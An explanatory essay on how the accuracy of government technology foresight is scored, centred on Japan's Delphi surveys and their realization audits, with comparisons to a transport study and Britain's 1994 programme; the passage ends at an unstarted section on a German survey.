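# How Accurate Have Government Technology Foresight Reports Been?

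## What official technology foresight is and how its forecasts are scored

Technology foresight is organised thinking about which technologies may arrive in the coming decades and what a government should do about them. Public bodies have practised it since the 1940s through expert surveys, committee reports, scenarios and trend studies that usually look ten years ahead or more. Reports from around 2000 to 2008 described the world of 2015, 2020 or 2025, so readers can now compare them with what happened. The comparison takes some care because only some kinds of statement in a foresight report can turn out to be false.

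A forecast is a statement that something will happen, by a date or with a probability, which a reader can later find true or false. Foresight is the wider exercise of thinking about possible futures to inform policy, and it may or may not include forecasts. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), sharply distinguishes forecasting models, which project past trends using a fixed view of how the system works, from futures work, which allows for the system itself to change. American usage is looser. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) found no single accepted definition of technology forecasting. Some of the definitions it collected are explicitly about prediction, while one from 1982 puts less emphasis on prediction than on identifying possible actions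 and their effects.

### Who commissions foresight, and why

The armed forces were the first to practise official technology foresight. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces, and the modern discipline arguably dates from that report, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Long lead times explain much of the military interest. A major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operational use, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), and the underlying science often takes another ten years or more. A defence ministry that funds research therefore relies on assumptions about the technology of 2050, even if nobody writes them down. Armed forces also fear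 being surprised, and the defence and intelligence sponsors of the National Research Council study wanted warning of disruptive technologies 10 to 20 years before an adversary could use them.

Civil ministries followed, mainly to decide which research to pay for. The OECD's *Special Issue on Government Technology Foresight Exercises* (1995) reviewed national programmes in Australia, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Meissner's *Results and Impact of National Foresight-Studies* later surveyed the leaders of such studies in 38 countries and received 35 replies. Over 90% of the countries had produced trend analyses and policy recommendations, and about 80% had used the results to set research priorities. Around three quarters had written scenarios or lists of key technologies, and half had drawn up roadmaps. National governments were the main users. Much of what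 these studies produce is therefore advice, which the forecasts are meant to support.

How far ahead an agency looks depends on the decision it has to make. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed staff at eleven US bodies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Offices that looked less than 5 years ahead wanted to react quickly to technologies already close to use. Those looking 5 to 20 years ahead were mostly deciding what to fund, and the few looking 20 to 30 years ahead were advising others on infrastructure or long-term strategy. Many interviewees said they needed help keeping up with existing technologies more than they needed forecasts.

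### The forms it takes

The Delphi survey matters most for scoring, because the large national surveys of this type attach a year to every statement. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, developed the method to avoid the faults of committees. The organisers send a questionnaire to experts, who answer separately and give reasons. The organisers then return an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts may revise their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers agree or stop changing. Japan's national surveys use two rounds and take the median year in the replies as the forecast for each "topic", or technology statement, as Yokoo (2011) explains in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*.

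A survey like that gives the group's forecast as a year. It doesn't give a probability, because the spread of the answers shows how far the experts disagreed, not how sure each of them was. Some other Delphi surveys only rank issues by priority, without dates. In the version that GO-Science recommends to civil servants, 12 to 16 experts each name about ten emerging issues, pick the most important from the pooled list and then rank those. GO-Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024) used a Delphi similarly, as part of an effort to map critical technologies to four national goals.

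An expert panel meets, debates and writes a joint text. The National Research Council lists the usual problems: one forceful member can sway the rest, irrelevant material can influence the outcome, and groupthink can set in. The members settle on wording they can all accept, which may well leave out years and numbers.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. The best-known case is Moore's law, in which the past rate of improvement in computer processing serves as a guide to future performance. Such a forecast gives a quantity for a specific year, so it is easy to check, but it is conditional on the forces behind the trend persisting.

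Scenarios are stories about different possible futures. Herman Kahn pioneered their formal use at RAND while thinking through nuclear deterrence. A common method combines two uncertainties, each with two outcomes, to get four scenarios. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), for example, combines whether Britain leads or follows in innovation with whether nations are open or closed. Scenario writers present each future as plausible but don't claim to expect any of them. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* sets out 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050 and states that they "are not predictions". Scoring scenarios as forecasts would be a mistake anyway, because at most one of four mutually exclusive scenarios can come true.

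Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. POST's *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024), from the UK Parliament's science office, gathered experts' suggestions and ranked them by priority. A scan lists developments considered worth attention, usually without dates or probabilities, so years later readers can mainly check whether it missed something big.

Roadmaps lay out the stages toward a goal. Their dates are targets that depend on money and effort, so a missed date may reflect the budget more than the quality of anyone's foresight. If a roadmap also states what performance a component will reach by a given year, that statement is an ordinary forecast.

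Many reports mix these forms, sometimes within a page. A scorer has to sort the text sentence by sentence before counting anything.

### Scoring, step by step

Scoring starts with extracting forecasts from the reports. The fullest published procedure is in Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The study included a forecast only if it had a clear time frame of at least ten years, a due date far enough in the past, an identifiable method behind it, and language specific enough to analyse. Sixteen documents yielded 761 such forecasts. Mullins could verify only 435 of them (57%), because time was limited and good enough records of what had happened were often missing.

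Wording causes the most trouble at this stage. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* compares some of the forecasts from that study. One from 1980 was that world population would rise 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check against census data. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. The National Research Council similarly distinguishes a "vision", such as the end of the petrol car, from a "signpost", such as a battery on sale that beats petrol on energy per kilogram, energy per litre and price. Official reports seem to lean towards visions. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts from government documents needed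 more interpretation than those from other sources, though they succeeded about as often.

Extracting forecasts from a text also changes them. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from 1990s publications. When an author wrote that a technology might become available if certain research went well, they recorded a claim that it would be available by 2020. This makes the statements comparable, but it gives careful and reckless authors the same score. Kott and Perconti acknowledged this, and declined to rank the forecasters partly because one had discussed his uncertainties at length, which the scoring had to ignore.

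The scorer must next decide what counts as a technology having "happened". It can exist in a laboratory, pass its tests, go on sale or spread through a whole society, and the first and last of these stages may be decades apart. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti used the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in real missions. They counted a technology if it had reached level 8, a finished system that has passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in experimental use in any technologically developed country. They sensibly did not require level 9, because a correctly forecast weapon may wait years for a war. The rule is still generous, and a score based on it is weak evidence of how widely people use the technology.

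The timing window comes next, and it sets how far the actual date may be from the forecast date. Mullins allows 30% of the horizon on either side, where the horizon is the number of years between when the forecast was made and the date it predicts. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A 25-year forecast gets seven and a half years on either side, so one that counts as a success may still be too imprecise for someone who had to plan around a particular year.

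Some assessors report only a realization rate, the share of topics that had been realized by the time of the assessment, regardless of the predicted date. Japan's assessors do this because the year a technology arrived is often hard to determine. The rate tends to rise the longer assessors wait.

Judges have the most discretion when they award partial credit. Mullins counts a forecast of 40% solar cell efficiency as partially realized if the cells reached 36%. The Japanese assessors also rate a topic "partially realized" when only some of its content has come about. Kott and Perconti had senior Army scientists score forecasts from 0 to 1, and the scientists did not always agree. Most gave full marks to the claim that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, but one gave it 0.7 and another gave it 0.3. Kott and Perconti then settled on the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the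 judges who knew the field best.

The percentage of forecasts that came true means little without a baseline, a simple forecast to compare it with, because anyone can score well by forecasting only safe things. The baseline might be a continuation of the existing trend, or a poll of educated people taken when the experts wrote, but old reports usually have neither. When Open Philanthropy had judges score a 1967 list of 100 innovations expected by 2000, they rated about 45% accurate, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether that was good. Multiple-choice questions can be compared with random guessing, which gets about one in three right when there are three options. Technology lists rarely allow this comparison, because almost every item is a forecast that something will arrive. A person who said yes to every item would match the experts' realization rate exactly, so the rate reflects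 how bold the list was as much as how well the experts judged.

Last, the scorer should look for important developments that the report missed. The percentages given so far cover only what the reports mentioned. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that their sources had missed, and they call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study and of the literature in general. The gap matters most for disruptive technologies, which the National Research Council observes are often disruptive because few experts saw them coming. To check for omissions, the scorer should list the major developments of the target year from independent sources before searching the report for them. Nobody can say how many such developments there were, so the check produces a list of omissions rather than a rate.

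### One invented report, three scores

Suppose a ministry published ten forecasts in 2005, all for 2015, and a reviewer scores them in 2025. If the reviewer allows a margin of 30% of the ten-year horizon, or three years either side of 2015, "on time" means 2012 to 2018.

| Number of forecasts | What had happened by 2025 | Happened at all, including partly | Happened in full | Happened in full and on time |
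|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | In full, in 2013 and 2016 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | In full, in 2020 and 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Only in part | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | **Score** | **70%** | **40%** | **20%** |

Depending on the scoring rule, the ministry can correctly report that 70% of its forecasts came true, and a critic can correctly report that 80% failed. Giving half credit for each partly fulfilled forecast produces a score of 55%. Widening the window from three years to five counts the technology that arrived in 2020 and raises the strictest score from 20% to 30%.

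The same thing happens with real data, though less dramatically. The 81 military forecasts score 0.76 when Kott and Perconti average the marks, and 81% when they count every statement that earned at least half a mark. The score rises to 89% when they count every statement that pointed to a line of research that had made significant advances and still attracted investment. This third rule is very lenient, because a technology could pass every review for fifty years while remaining twenty years away, as long as research kept making significant advances and attracting investment.

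### Four verdicts for single reports

Readings of single reports need categories that keep these differences visible. Four are enough:

- The forecast came about in the stated form and time.
- It came about partly or late.
- It did not come about.
- It was too vague to score.

The invented report gets two, five, three and none. Readers who prefer a stricter or looser rule can estimate how it would change the total. An early arrival counts as on time if the forecast was worded "by 2015" rather than "in 2015".

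Many scorers drop vague claims. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information", along with whole publications that gave too little technical detail. This is reasonable for studying how well specific forecasts do, but misleading for judging how good a given report was, because it rewards vague wording. If the ministry had worded its three failures too loosely to be judged, dropping them would raise its scores from 70%, 40% and 20% to 100%, 57% and 29%, even though it knew no more about the future.

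Open Philanthropy points out that a judge can still give a firm verdict on a loosely worded claim if every reasonable reading of it is true, or every one is false. Such a claim belongs in the fourth group only if fair readers could disagree about whether it was right. Claims in that group would have been of very little use to an official setting a budget in 2005, so the report's score should reflect them.

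## Japan's audits of its own expert surveys

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, and according to Yokoo, no other country has run such a survey without a break. Since the early 1990s, Japan has also checked what became of its old forecasts. About 70% of the topics in the first five surveys have come about at least in part. Partial successes outnumbered full ones in the assessments made some twenty years after each survey, and the people who made the most recent assessments were also working on the next survey.

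### Who judges the old topics

The Japanese government imported the Delphi method from the United States while Japan was still catching up with the industrialised nations. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, writes that officials saw a lack of strategic vision in science and technology and wanted a shared view of the future to guide industry. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the Delphi survey since its fifth edition in 1992. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, note that the twelfth edition followed in 2025.

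The first five surveys covered 4,320 topics in total, with 644 in the first and 1,149 in the fifth. Each looked about thirty years ahead. Committees of specialists choose the topics and nominate the respondents. In the eighth survey, the committees mostly kept to topics they thought achievable within thirty years, according to NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005). Respondents also had to assume that there would be no world war in the meantime, and no natural disaster severe enough to wreck the economy.

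The audits began with the fifth survey, when NISTEP had experts look back at the first. Each later survey has added one more old survey to the review. For the ninth, NISTEP set up twelve panels with a total of 135 members from universities, companies and public institutes. Their main job was to write the new topics and analyse the answers. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) lists the old topics on the agenda of one meeting per panel, in January 2010, along with the interim results of the new questionnaire. If the panels covered all 4,320 topics, each had an average of 360 to judge. Members may well have prepared, but they can't have discussed many topics for long.

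The panels reached their verdicts by discussion, as Yokoo explains in the Japanese original of her article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010). They judged each topic fully realized, partially realized or not realized. "Partially realized" covers topics that have partly come about and topics that are true on one reading and false on another. A stricter scorer would call the second kind too vague to score, but the Japanese audits count them as successes.

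The verdicts do not depend on the forecast year, so a technology that arrived twenty years late counts the same as one that arrived on time. But NISTEP re-audits the same surveys about every five years, and a topic that failed one audit and passed the next must have come about in between, at least in the judges' view. Comparing audits would therefore roughly date many topics, which is precise enough to test thirty-year forecasts.

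### About 70% realized

In the 2010 audit, the panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to be fully or partly realized. Cuhls gives similar figures of 69, 68, 73 and 66% for the first four. Yokoo takes this as evidence that the surveys are reasonably reliable. She points out that a perfect score was never possible, because the lists sometimes included rival technologies that could not all succeed and some deliberately ambitious topics. But if committees picked topics largely because they looked feasible, much of the 70% is due to that choice, and we can infer little from it about the dates that respondents then supplied.

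As a survey ages, the share of full successes grows, but the share of failures stays close to 30%. Yokoo concludes that the failed topics either could not be achieved within a few decades or were no longer worth pursuing.

Forecasts about the environment, safety, health care and the life sciences do well when partial realization is counted. Those about information and communications technology do well on the stricter measure of full realization. Forecasts about transport and energy do badly, and Cuhls reports the same weakness in the first four surveys. Topics that the original respondents rated as unimportant also tended not to be realized, although some in information technology were.

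Topics expected sooner were generally more likely to come about. NISTEP audited the first four surveys for the eighth edition and found that about 90% of the topics expected within ten years had come about, apparently counting partial cases. The share was 80% for topics expected in 11 to 15 years, 70% for 16 to 20 years, 50% for 21 to 25 years and 30% for the most distant ones. The third survey did not follow this pattern.

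Some of that decline follows from the method. Something that experts in 1987 expected within ten years could arrive seven years late and still count in 2004, while something they expected in 25 years was not due until 2012. But NISTEP reports the same pattern for the 1971 survey, whose thirty-year horizon had passed by 2004. The respondents could evidently tell nearer technologies from more distant ones, but that doesn't show they could predict the right year.

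### Full realization fell from 28% to 10%

The audits carried out about twenty years after each survey show less consistent results. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* compiles them. The institute, which has long carried out the surveys with NISTEP, wanted to know why the later ones were doing worse. The last column below adds a score that gives half credit for partial realization.

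| Survey | Year assessed | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 45.5% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 43.5% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The share of topics fully realized fell with each survey, by almost two thirds overall. The combined rate of full and partial realization obscures this decline because partial realizations offset it, making up 56% of the successes in the first survey and 85% in the fifth. Later topics had about as much time to be realized as earlier ones, since the assessors waited 17 or 18 years after publication in every case.

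The Institute for Future Engineering attributes part of the change to the kinds of topics in the surveys. Each topic named a stage: the explanation of a phenomenon, development, practical use or widespread use. Whether a technology spreads depends on social conditions, and assessors find it hard to say when it has spread enough, so they often choose the partial verdict. Topics about widespread use made up 19% of the first survey and 25%, 31%, 26% and 27% of the next four.

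This explanation is reasonable but accounts for too little of the decline. In the extreme case where no topic about widespread use was ever fully realized, the remaining 81% of the first survey's topics would have had a full realization rate of about 35%. At that rate, the fifth survey, where 73% of topics concerned other stages, would have scored about 25%, but it scored 10%. The timing doesn't fit either, because widespread-use topics became slightly less common between the third and fifth surveys, while the full realization rate halved.

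A shift towards longer horizons fits the results better. The institute also sorted topics by how soon the respondents had expected them, and the short-term group made up 24.2, 31.7, 26.8, 13.0 and 1.7% of the five surveys, from first to last. If 49% of short-term topics and 9% of all others had come about in full, the surveys would have scored 19, 22, 20, 14 and 10%. They actually scored 28, 21, 20, 16 and 10%. Those two rates are guesses made to fit the results, so the match proves nothing by itself, but a gap of that size is plausible given how much better near-term topics did in the 2004 audit. If it is roughly right, the experts of 1992 scored lower than those of 1977 because they had harder questions, not because they were worse forecasters.

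The first survey still did nine points better than this would predict. Perhaps its topics were easier, because other countries already had some of the technologies Japan was trying to acquire. The judges may also have changed. The 1989 judges gave the partial verdict to 36% of topics and the 1994 judges gave it to 63%, a big jump for two surveys only six years apart. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

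The institute also interprets the decline more favourably. Respondents had rated the few fully realized topics from the fifth survey as highly important, whereas many important topics from the first survey remained unrealized. This might matter to a ministry choosing research projects, but it is irrelevant to the forecasts' accuracy.

NISTEP has since changed the questions. The eighth survey generally left the stage out of its topics. For example, "An effective means of preventing cancer metastasis will come into practical use" became an effective technology for preventing metastasis. Many topics in the ninth survey named a stage again. In both surveys, respondents gave separate dates for when a technology would work and when society would be using it, so future assessors can judge the two steps separately.

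### The audit of the 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys

NISTEP later commissioned the same institute, the Institute for Future Engineering, to assess 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The institute reported in *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) that about 70% were fully or partly realized. Kurogi and Yokoo also examined the twenty-year record of past topics for NISTEP in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023).

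The assessors first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, and gave each topic a provisional verdict, with "unknown" as an extra option. For topics they could not judge objectively, they then sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. Finally, people with experience of earlier foresight exercises decided the open cases and checked the earlier verdicts in field-specific meetings and in interviews.

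This method is a clear improvement on judging hundreds of topics by discussion, because another researcher could in principle check the evidence. It may still overcount successes, because companies rarely issue press releases about products that disappoint. The questionnaire also mainly covered topics that had not passed at the first stage, so a doubtful failure was more likely to get a second opinion than a doubtful success. The final check of earlier verdicts would have caught some of these errors.

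The choice of topics had the opposite effect. The 1,596 topics comprised all 1,065 from the 2001 survey, 384 that appeared only in the 1997 survey and 147 from the 1992 survey. The 147 were included because the 2010 panels had judged them unrealized, so the sample contained the 1992 survey's failures but not its successes. This had a limited effect on the overall rate. If none of the 147 had been realized since, the rate for the other 1,449 topics would be about 77%, and if all of them had, it would be about 67%. The 1997 and 2001 surveys therefore did about as well as the earlier ones on the combined measure.

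Repeated topics make it harder to compare individual surveys. The assessors counted a topic that appeared in both the 1997 and 2001 surveys only once, under the later survey. They did this even when the 2001 committee had set a higher target or moved on to a later stage of development, so some 1997 forecasts may have come true in their original form without being counted as realized. The combined rate also does not show whether full realization kept falling after the fifth survey.

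### Why topics failed

The panels chose a reason for each unrealized topic: technical problems, social problems, cost, an alternative technology or too little need. Technical problems were the most common reason overall and accounted for more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health care. Experts in the 1992 survey expected an HIV vaccine in 2003 and extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors in 2008, but neither had appeared when the panels met.

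Cost matters most for energy, transport, construction, space and the sea. Cost was the reason given for the failure of deep-sea mining, which experts had expected to be economic by 2006. Social problems delayed the disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste, which experts had expected by 2009, and kept organ transplants below European and American levels.

Forecasts in the early surveys, which had more topics about everyday life, often failed because there was little need for the technology. NISTEP found that this was by far the main reason for failed forecasts about home life, leisure and construction in the 1977 survey. A later example is the electronic newspaper broadcast to subscribers, which experts in 1987 expected to be in wide use by 2001. Respondents had generally given such topics low importance ratings at the time, which was an early sign that the forecasts might fail.

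Alternative technologies caused about 30% of the forecast failures in communications in the fourth and fifth surveys. (Yokoo's Japanese text makes clear that this figure covers only communications, although the English version reads as if it covered every field.) The 1992 respondents expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to link almost every country by 2004, and they expected car navigation based on a fibre-optic gyroscope the same year. Other technologies gave callers and drivers roughly what the experts had in mind. It is still fair to count both forecasts as "not realized", since anyone who had invested in ISDN because of the forecast would have backed the wrong system.

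Cuhls objects to counting realizations at all. If a government reads a forecast, changes its priorities and stops supporting a technology, the topic will go unrealized even though the survey was useful. This is a good argument against using the realization rate to measure a survey's value, but it is less persuasive as an explanation of the failures, because most of them had technical causes. Still, none of the five reasons covers a deliberate decision to stop, and some such decisions may have been recorded under cost or low need.

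### Topics that came back in survey after survey

The surveys' best-known successes are their forecasts of services delivered over a network. In 1971 experts expected a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. Later respondents expected a nationwide exchange for second-hand goods by 1994 and searchable electronic libraries of text, pictures and film by 2005. Yokoo counts all of these as at least partly realized and notes that the word "internet" never appeared. The wording probably helped, because these topics describe what people would be able to do and mostly leave the means open. The ISDN topic named a particular system, and the forecast failed when that system did.

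A realized topic can also become a problem again. Experts in 1971 expected a nationwide emergency medical network by 1986, and Japan largely built one. But the ninth survey included a regional system that could correct local differences in emergency care, which respondents expected in 2021. Yokoo suggests that the established system had become inadequate as society changed.

The prevention of cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, shows the opposite pattern. Some surveys listed the topic under both medicine and life science, and so produced two dates.

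| Survey | Expected year of practical use |
|---|---|
| Second (1977) | 1993 |
| Third (1982) | 1999 and 2003 |
| Fourth (1987) | 2002 and 2005 |
| Fifth (1992) | 2007 and 2011 |
| Ninth (2010) | 2032 (technique established by 2023) |

Over 33 years, the expected date moved 39 years later. Each group of experts put success roughly 15 to 20 years away, which looks more like a habitual answer to a hard problem than an estimate based on progress. An official could not have seen this pattern in a single survey, but comparing the dates from several could have raised suspicion by the late 1980s.

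Whether solar cell forecasts were judged realized depended heavily on the specification. In 1971, experts expected cell materials with an efficiency above 20% by 1984, and the panels judged this realized. They judged the same of the 1982 forecast of amorphous silicon cells above 8%. The 1987 and 1992 surveys covered large-area amorphous silicon cells above 20%, which experts expected in 1998 and 2004 respectively, but these had not been achieved by 2010. The ninth survey kept the 20% target for large, cheap thin-film cells but no longer specified the material.

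The forecast date for city traffic control also slipped repeatedly, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. This case raises doubts about the panels' verdicts. The 1971 topic was a comprehensive system for smooth traffic in metropolitan areas of more than a million people. The 1982 topic was nearly identical, but focused on cars and required wide use in cities of more than half a million. That sounds at least as demanding, yet the panels judged that the 1982 version had been partially realized and the 1971 version had not.

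Cloning came sooner than most experts expected. The 1971 respondents thought researchers would be able to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult body cell, in February 1997, so that forecast was about three years out. Respondents to the sixth survey, who answered just before the announcement, were much further off, giving 2015 as the year for cloning livestock from body cells. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the Japanese wording referred to practical use, which comes later than a first success.

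Yokoo sees cloning as an example of a typical weakness of the Delphi method. The published date is the median answer, so a few experts who foresee a breakthrough barely affect it. She is also cautious about the apparent success of the 1971 forecast. In her Japanese text, the predicted date of 2000 means only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

### Life-science topics ahead of their dates

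Like cloning, many other topics in biology and medicine came earlier than experts expected. In the fifth survey, respondents did not expect 46 life-science topics, nearly half of those in the field, to be realized until 2010 or later. At the end of 2009, the panels judged 29 of them to be at least partly realized. Energy and space also had many distant topics, but only one or two in each field came early. Yokoo thinks experts may be too quick to assume that anything in the life sciences will take a long time, and warns against taking comfort from this.

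The fourth survey produced a similar result. In 2004, assessors judged that 64 of its 202 topics with forecast dates of 2005 or later had already been at least partly realized. These included 17 of 34 topics in the life sciences and 13 of 31 in health care, but only 3 of 25 in energy and 4 of 18 in space, according to NISTEP. The same difference between fields appeared in two separate audits, which makes it one of the more dependable findings in the Japanese record.

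It is unclear how early these topics really were. Only 3 of the 64 had been fully realized, and experts had expected those in 2005 or 2006, a year or two after the assessment. The other 61 were partly realized. A technology accurately forecast for 2016 ought to be partly realized by 2004, so partial realization before the forecast date does not show that the experts were too pessimistic. Some of the life-science topics may have been exactly on schedule.

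The list of topics that came more than five years early has the same problem. Yokoo names thirteen from the fifth survey, nine of them in the life sciences or health care, and the panels had judged every one only partially realized. Some are easy to accept, such as a direct brain-computer interface, which experts had expected in 2020 and which existed in early forms by 2009. Others are much harder to accept, such as the topic that human efforts to use natural energy and limit man-made heat would help balance the earth's heat budget by 2016. The panels judged it partially realized in 2009, and it is hard to think of anything that could have happened by then to make them call it a failure.

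## Outside researchers' checks on government expert surveys

Researchers outside the agencies have reported much lower scores than Japan's 70%. A Russian team put the accuracy of Japan's transport forecasts at about 25%. In a check of British forecasts from 1994, far fewer technologies had arrived after twelve years than the experts had expected within ten. Most of the gap may come from different definitions of success rather than from government judges being more lenient than outsiders, since Japan's own judges gave scores of only 10 to 28% when they counted full successes alone.

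### A quarter of Japan's transport forecasts

In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) examined 167 transport topics from Japan's 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys. The topics ranged from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles and gave 647 observations. About 25% of the forecasts were accurate (26.4% in the first round of the surveys and 23.4% in the second). Forecasts about aviation and rail were the least accurate. Their university, HSE, summarised the results in *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*.

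HSE University says that three out of four forecasts "have not been realised", a figure that probably includes some technologies that did arrive, but at the wrong time. The score almost certainly depends on dates as well as on whether a technology arrived. Both rounds of a Delphi survey ask about the same topics, so if only arrival mattered, the two rounds should have scored the same, apart from the effect of any topics missing from one of them. Only the forecast year changes between rounds.

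The university gives no timing window, so a reader can't tell whether a technology that came two years late would count as a correct forecast. The surveys also looked thirty years ahead, so some topics from 2001 may not be due until around 2030. Counting those as failures would make the score too low.

Tatiana Kulakova, a co-author of the study, attributes the low score partly to transport itself, where infrastructure lasts for decades, institutions change slowly, and environmental limits further delay new technology. Japan's own audits also found that transport forecasts did badly, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's scoring.

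The study found that forecasts were least accurate for technologies at the middle stage of development, when they were first being put to practical use or undergoing early improvement. Accuracy was much higher both for technologies still in research and for those already spreading. Alexey Sukharev, a co-author, suggests that experts struggle to pick the commercial winner among several similar solutions, such as battery and hydrogen cars. The failed forecast of a worldwide ISDN network fits this explanation well.

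The result also casts some doubt on the Institute for Future Engineering's explanation that Japan's scores fell partly because of topics about widespread use. In transport, at least, forecasts about adoption did better than forecasts about first use. Both findings could still be true, because the institute was explaining why judges so often chose the partial verdict, which may or may not count as accurate in the newer study.

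### Britain's ten-year forecasts

Britain ran its own large Delphi survey as part of the Technology Foresight Programme, which the government launched in 1994. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) re-examined three of the programme's fifteen panels. Respondents had expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had by 2006.

This looks much worse than the 90% for Japan's near-term topics, but the British forecasts faced a harder test. A British technology expected in 2004 had only two more years to appear before the check, while Japan's topics had about seven or more, and partial successes apparently counted there too. Some of the British statements may well have come true since.

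Waiting longer would not make the forecast dates correct, though, and the errors were consistently too early. One plausible explanation is that experts may have sincerely believed their technologies were close. Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, warn that specialists working on a technology often give rather optimistic estimates. They recommend also asking well-informed people outside the field.

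The other explanation is that respondents answered strategically. According to POST, the programme was a flagship of government science policy, meant to link public research spending more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life. Anyone who wanted money for a field had a reason to make its technologies look nearly ready. Optimism and strategy both produce dates that are too early, so we can't tell which was at work just from the fact that technologies arrived late. A survey that didn't affect funding would be a better test, because sincere optimists would still give dates that were too early.

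The programme was also rushed. The Royal Society complained of exceptionally tight timetables and too little secretarial support, which pushed panels to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed their data, and found that the organisers had briefed the panels poorly about their objectives. Haste probably made the results less reliable, but it doesn't obviously explain why the predicted dates were too early rather than too late.

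*Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) records that the next British programme had no Delphi survey. Its organisers played down the setting of research priorities and tried to build a "forward thinking culture" instead. Most of the earlier survey's forecasts were not yet due, so their failure can't have been the reason for dropping the survey.

### How 70% and 25% can both be right

Differences in partial credit, field, timing rule and judges could explain the gap between Japan's 70% and the 25% for transport. The Japanese surveys have now been scored enough to show how much partial credit matters.

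| Topics | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, first five surveys, audited in 2010 | Full or partial realization, at any time | About 70% |
| All fields, 1992 survey, audited in 2009 | Full or partial realization, at any time | 68% |
| All fields, 1992 survey, audited in 2009 | Full realization only, at any time | 10% |
| Transport, 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, examined by Niyazov and colleagues | Realization, apparently with some limit on timing | About 25% |

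Partial credit is the only one of the four differences whose effect can be isolated from the published numbers. The second and third rows come from the same judges, rating the same topics on the same date. Excluding partial successes lowers the score by 58 points, which is more than the gap between 70% and 25%. The 1992 survey is the most extreme case, but the first five surveys average only 19% on full realization after about twenty years. A score of 25% is therefore not low by the standard of Japan's own audits if it excludes partial successes, but if it includes them, the other three differences have to explain the whole gap.

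Arithmetically, the focus on transport could also explain the whole gap between 70% and 25%. Transport supplied only 60 of the 1,065 topics in the 2001 survey, so a low score there would hardly affect the total. If the survey scored 70% overall and its transport topics scored 25% under the same rule, the remaining topics would need to score only about 73%. The 25% should therefore not be used to estimate how well experts forecast medicine or computing, and the 70% is of little use to a transport ministry.

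Timing is harder to assess separately because Japan's published verdicts ignore the forecast year, but we can estimate an upper limit for the 1992 survey. According to NISTEP, respondents expected about 80% of its topics to come about between 2001 and 2010. If those dates were spread evenly, over 70% of all topics were due by the end of 2009, when the panels had judged just 10% of all topics fully realized. Even if all the realized topics were due by then, they made up at most about one in seven of the due topics. This check is similar to the British one, and the result is just as poor.

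Many of the 1992 topics had been partly realized by 2009, so a ministry that had prepared for them would not have wasted all its effort. But the finished technology was usually not ready by the forecast year.

These figures do not show that outsiders are stricter judges. A fair comparison would need both groups to judge the same topics under the same rule. The material for such a comparison exists, since the Institute for Future Engineering's 2022 assessment and the transport study cover the same three surveys. Anyone with both sets of verdicts could match them topic by topic, then apply the forecast dates separately. This would show how often the judges disagree and by how many points the timing rule lowers the score.

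### A German survey with Japan's questions

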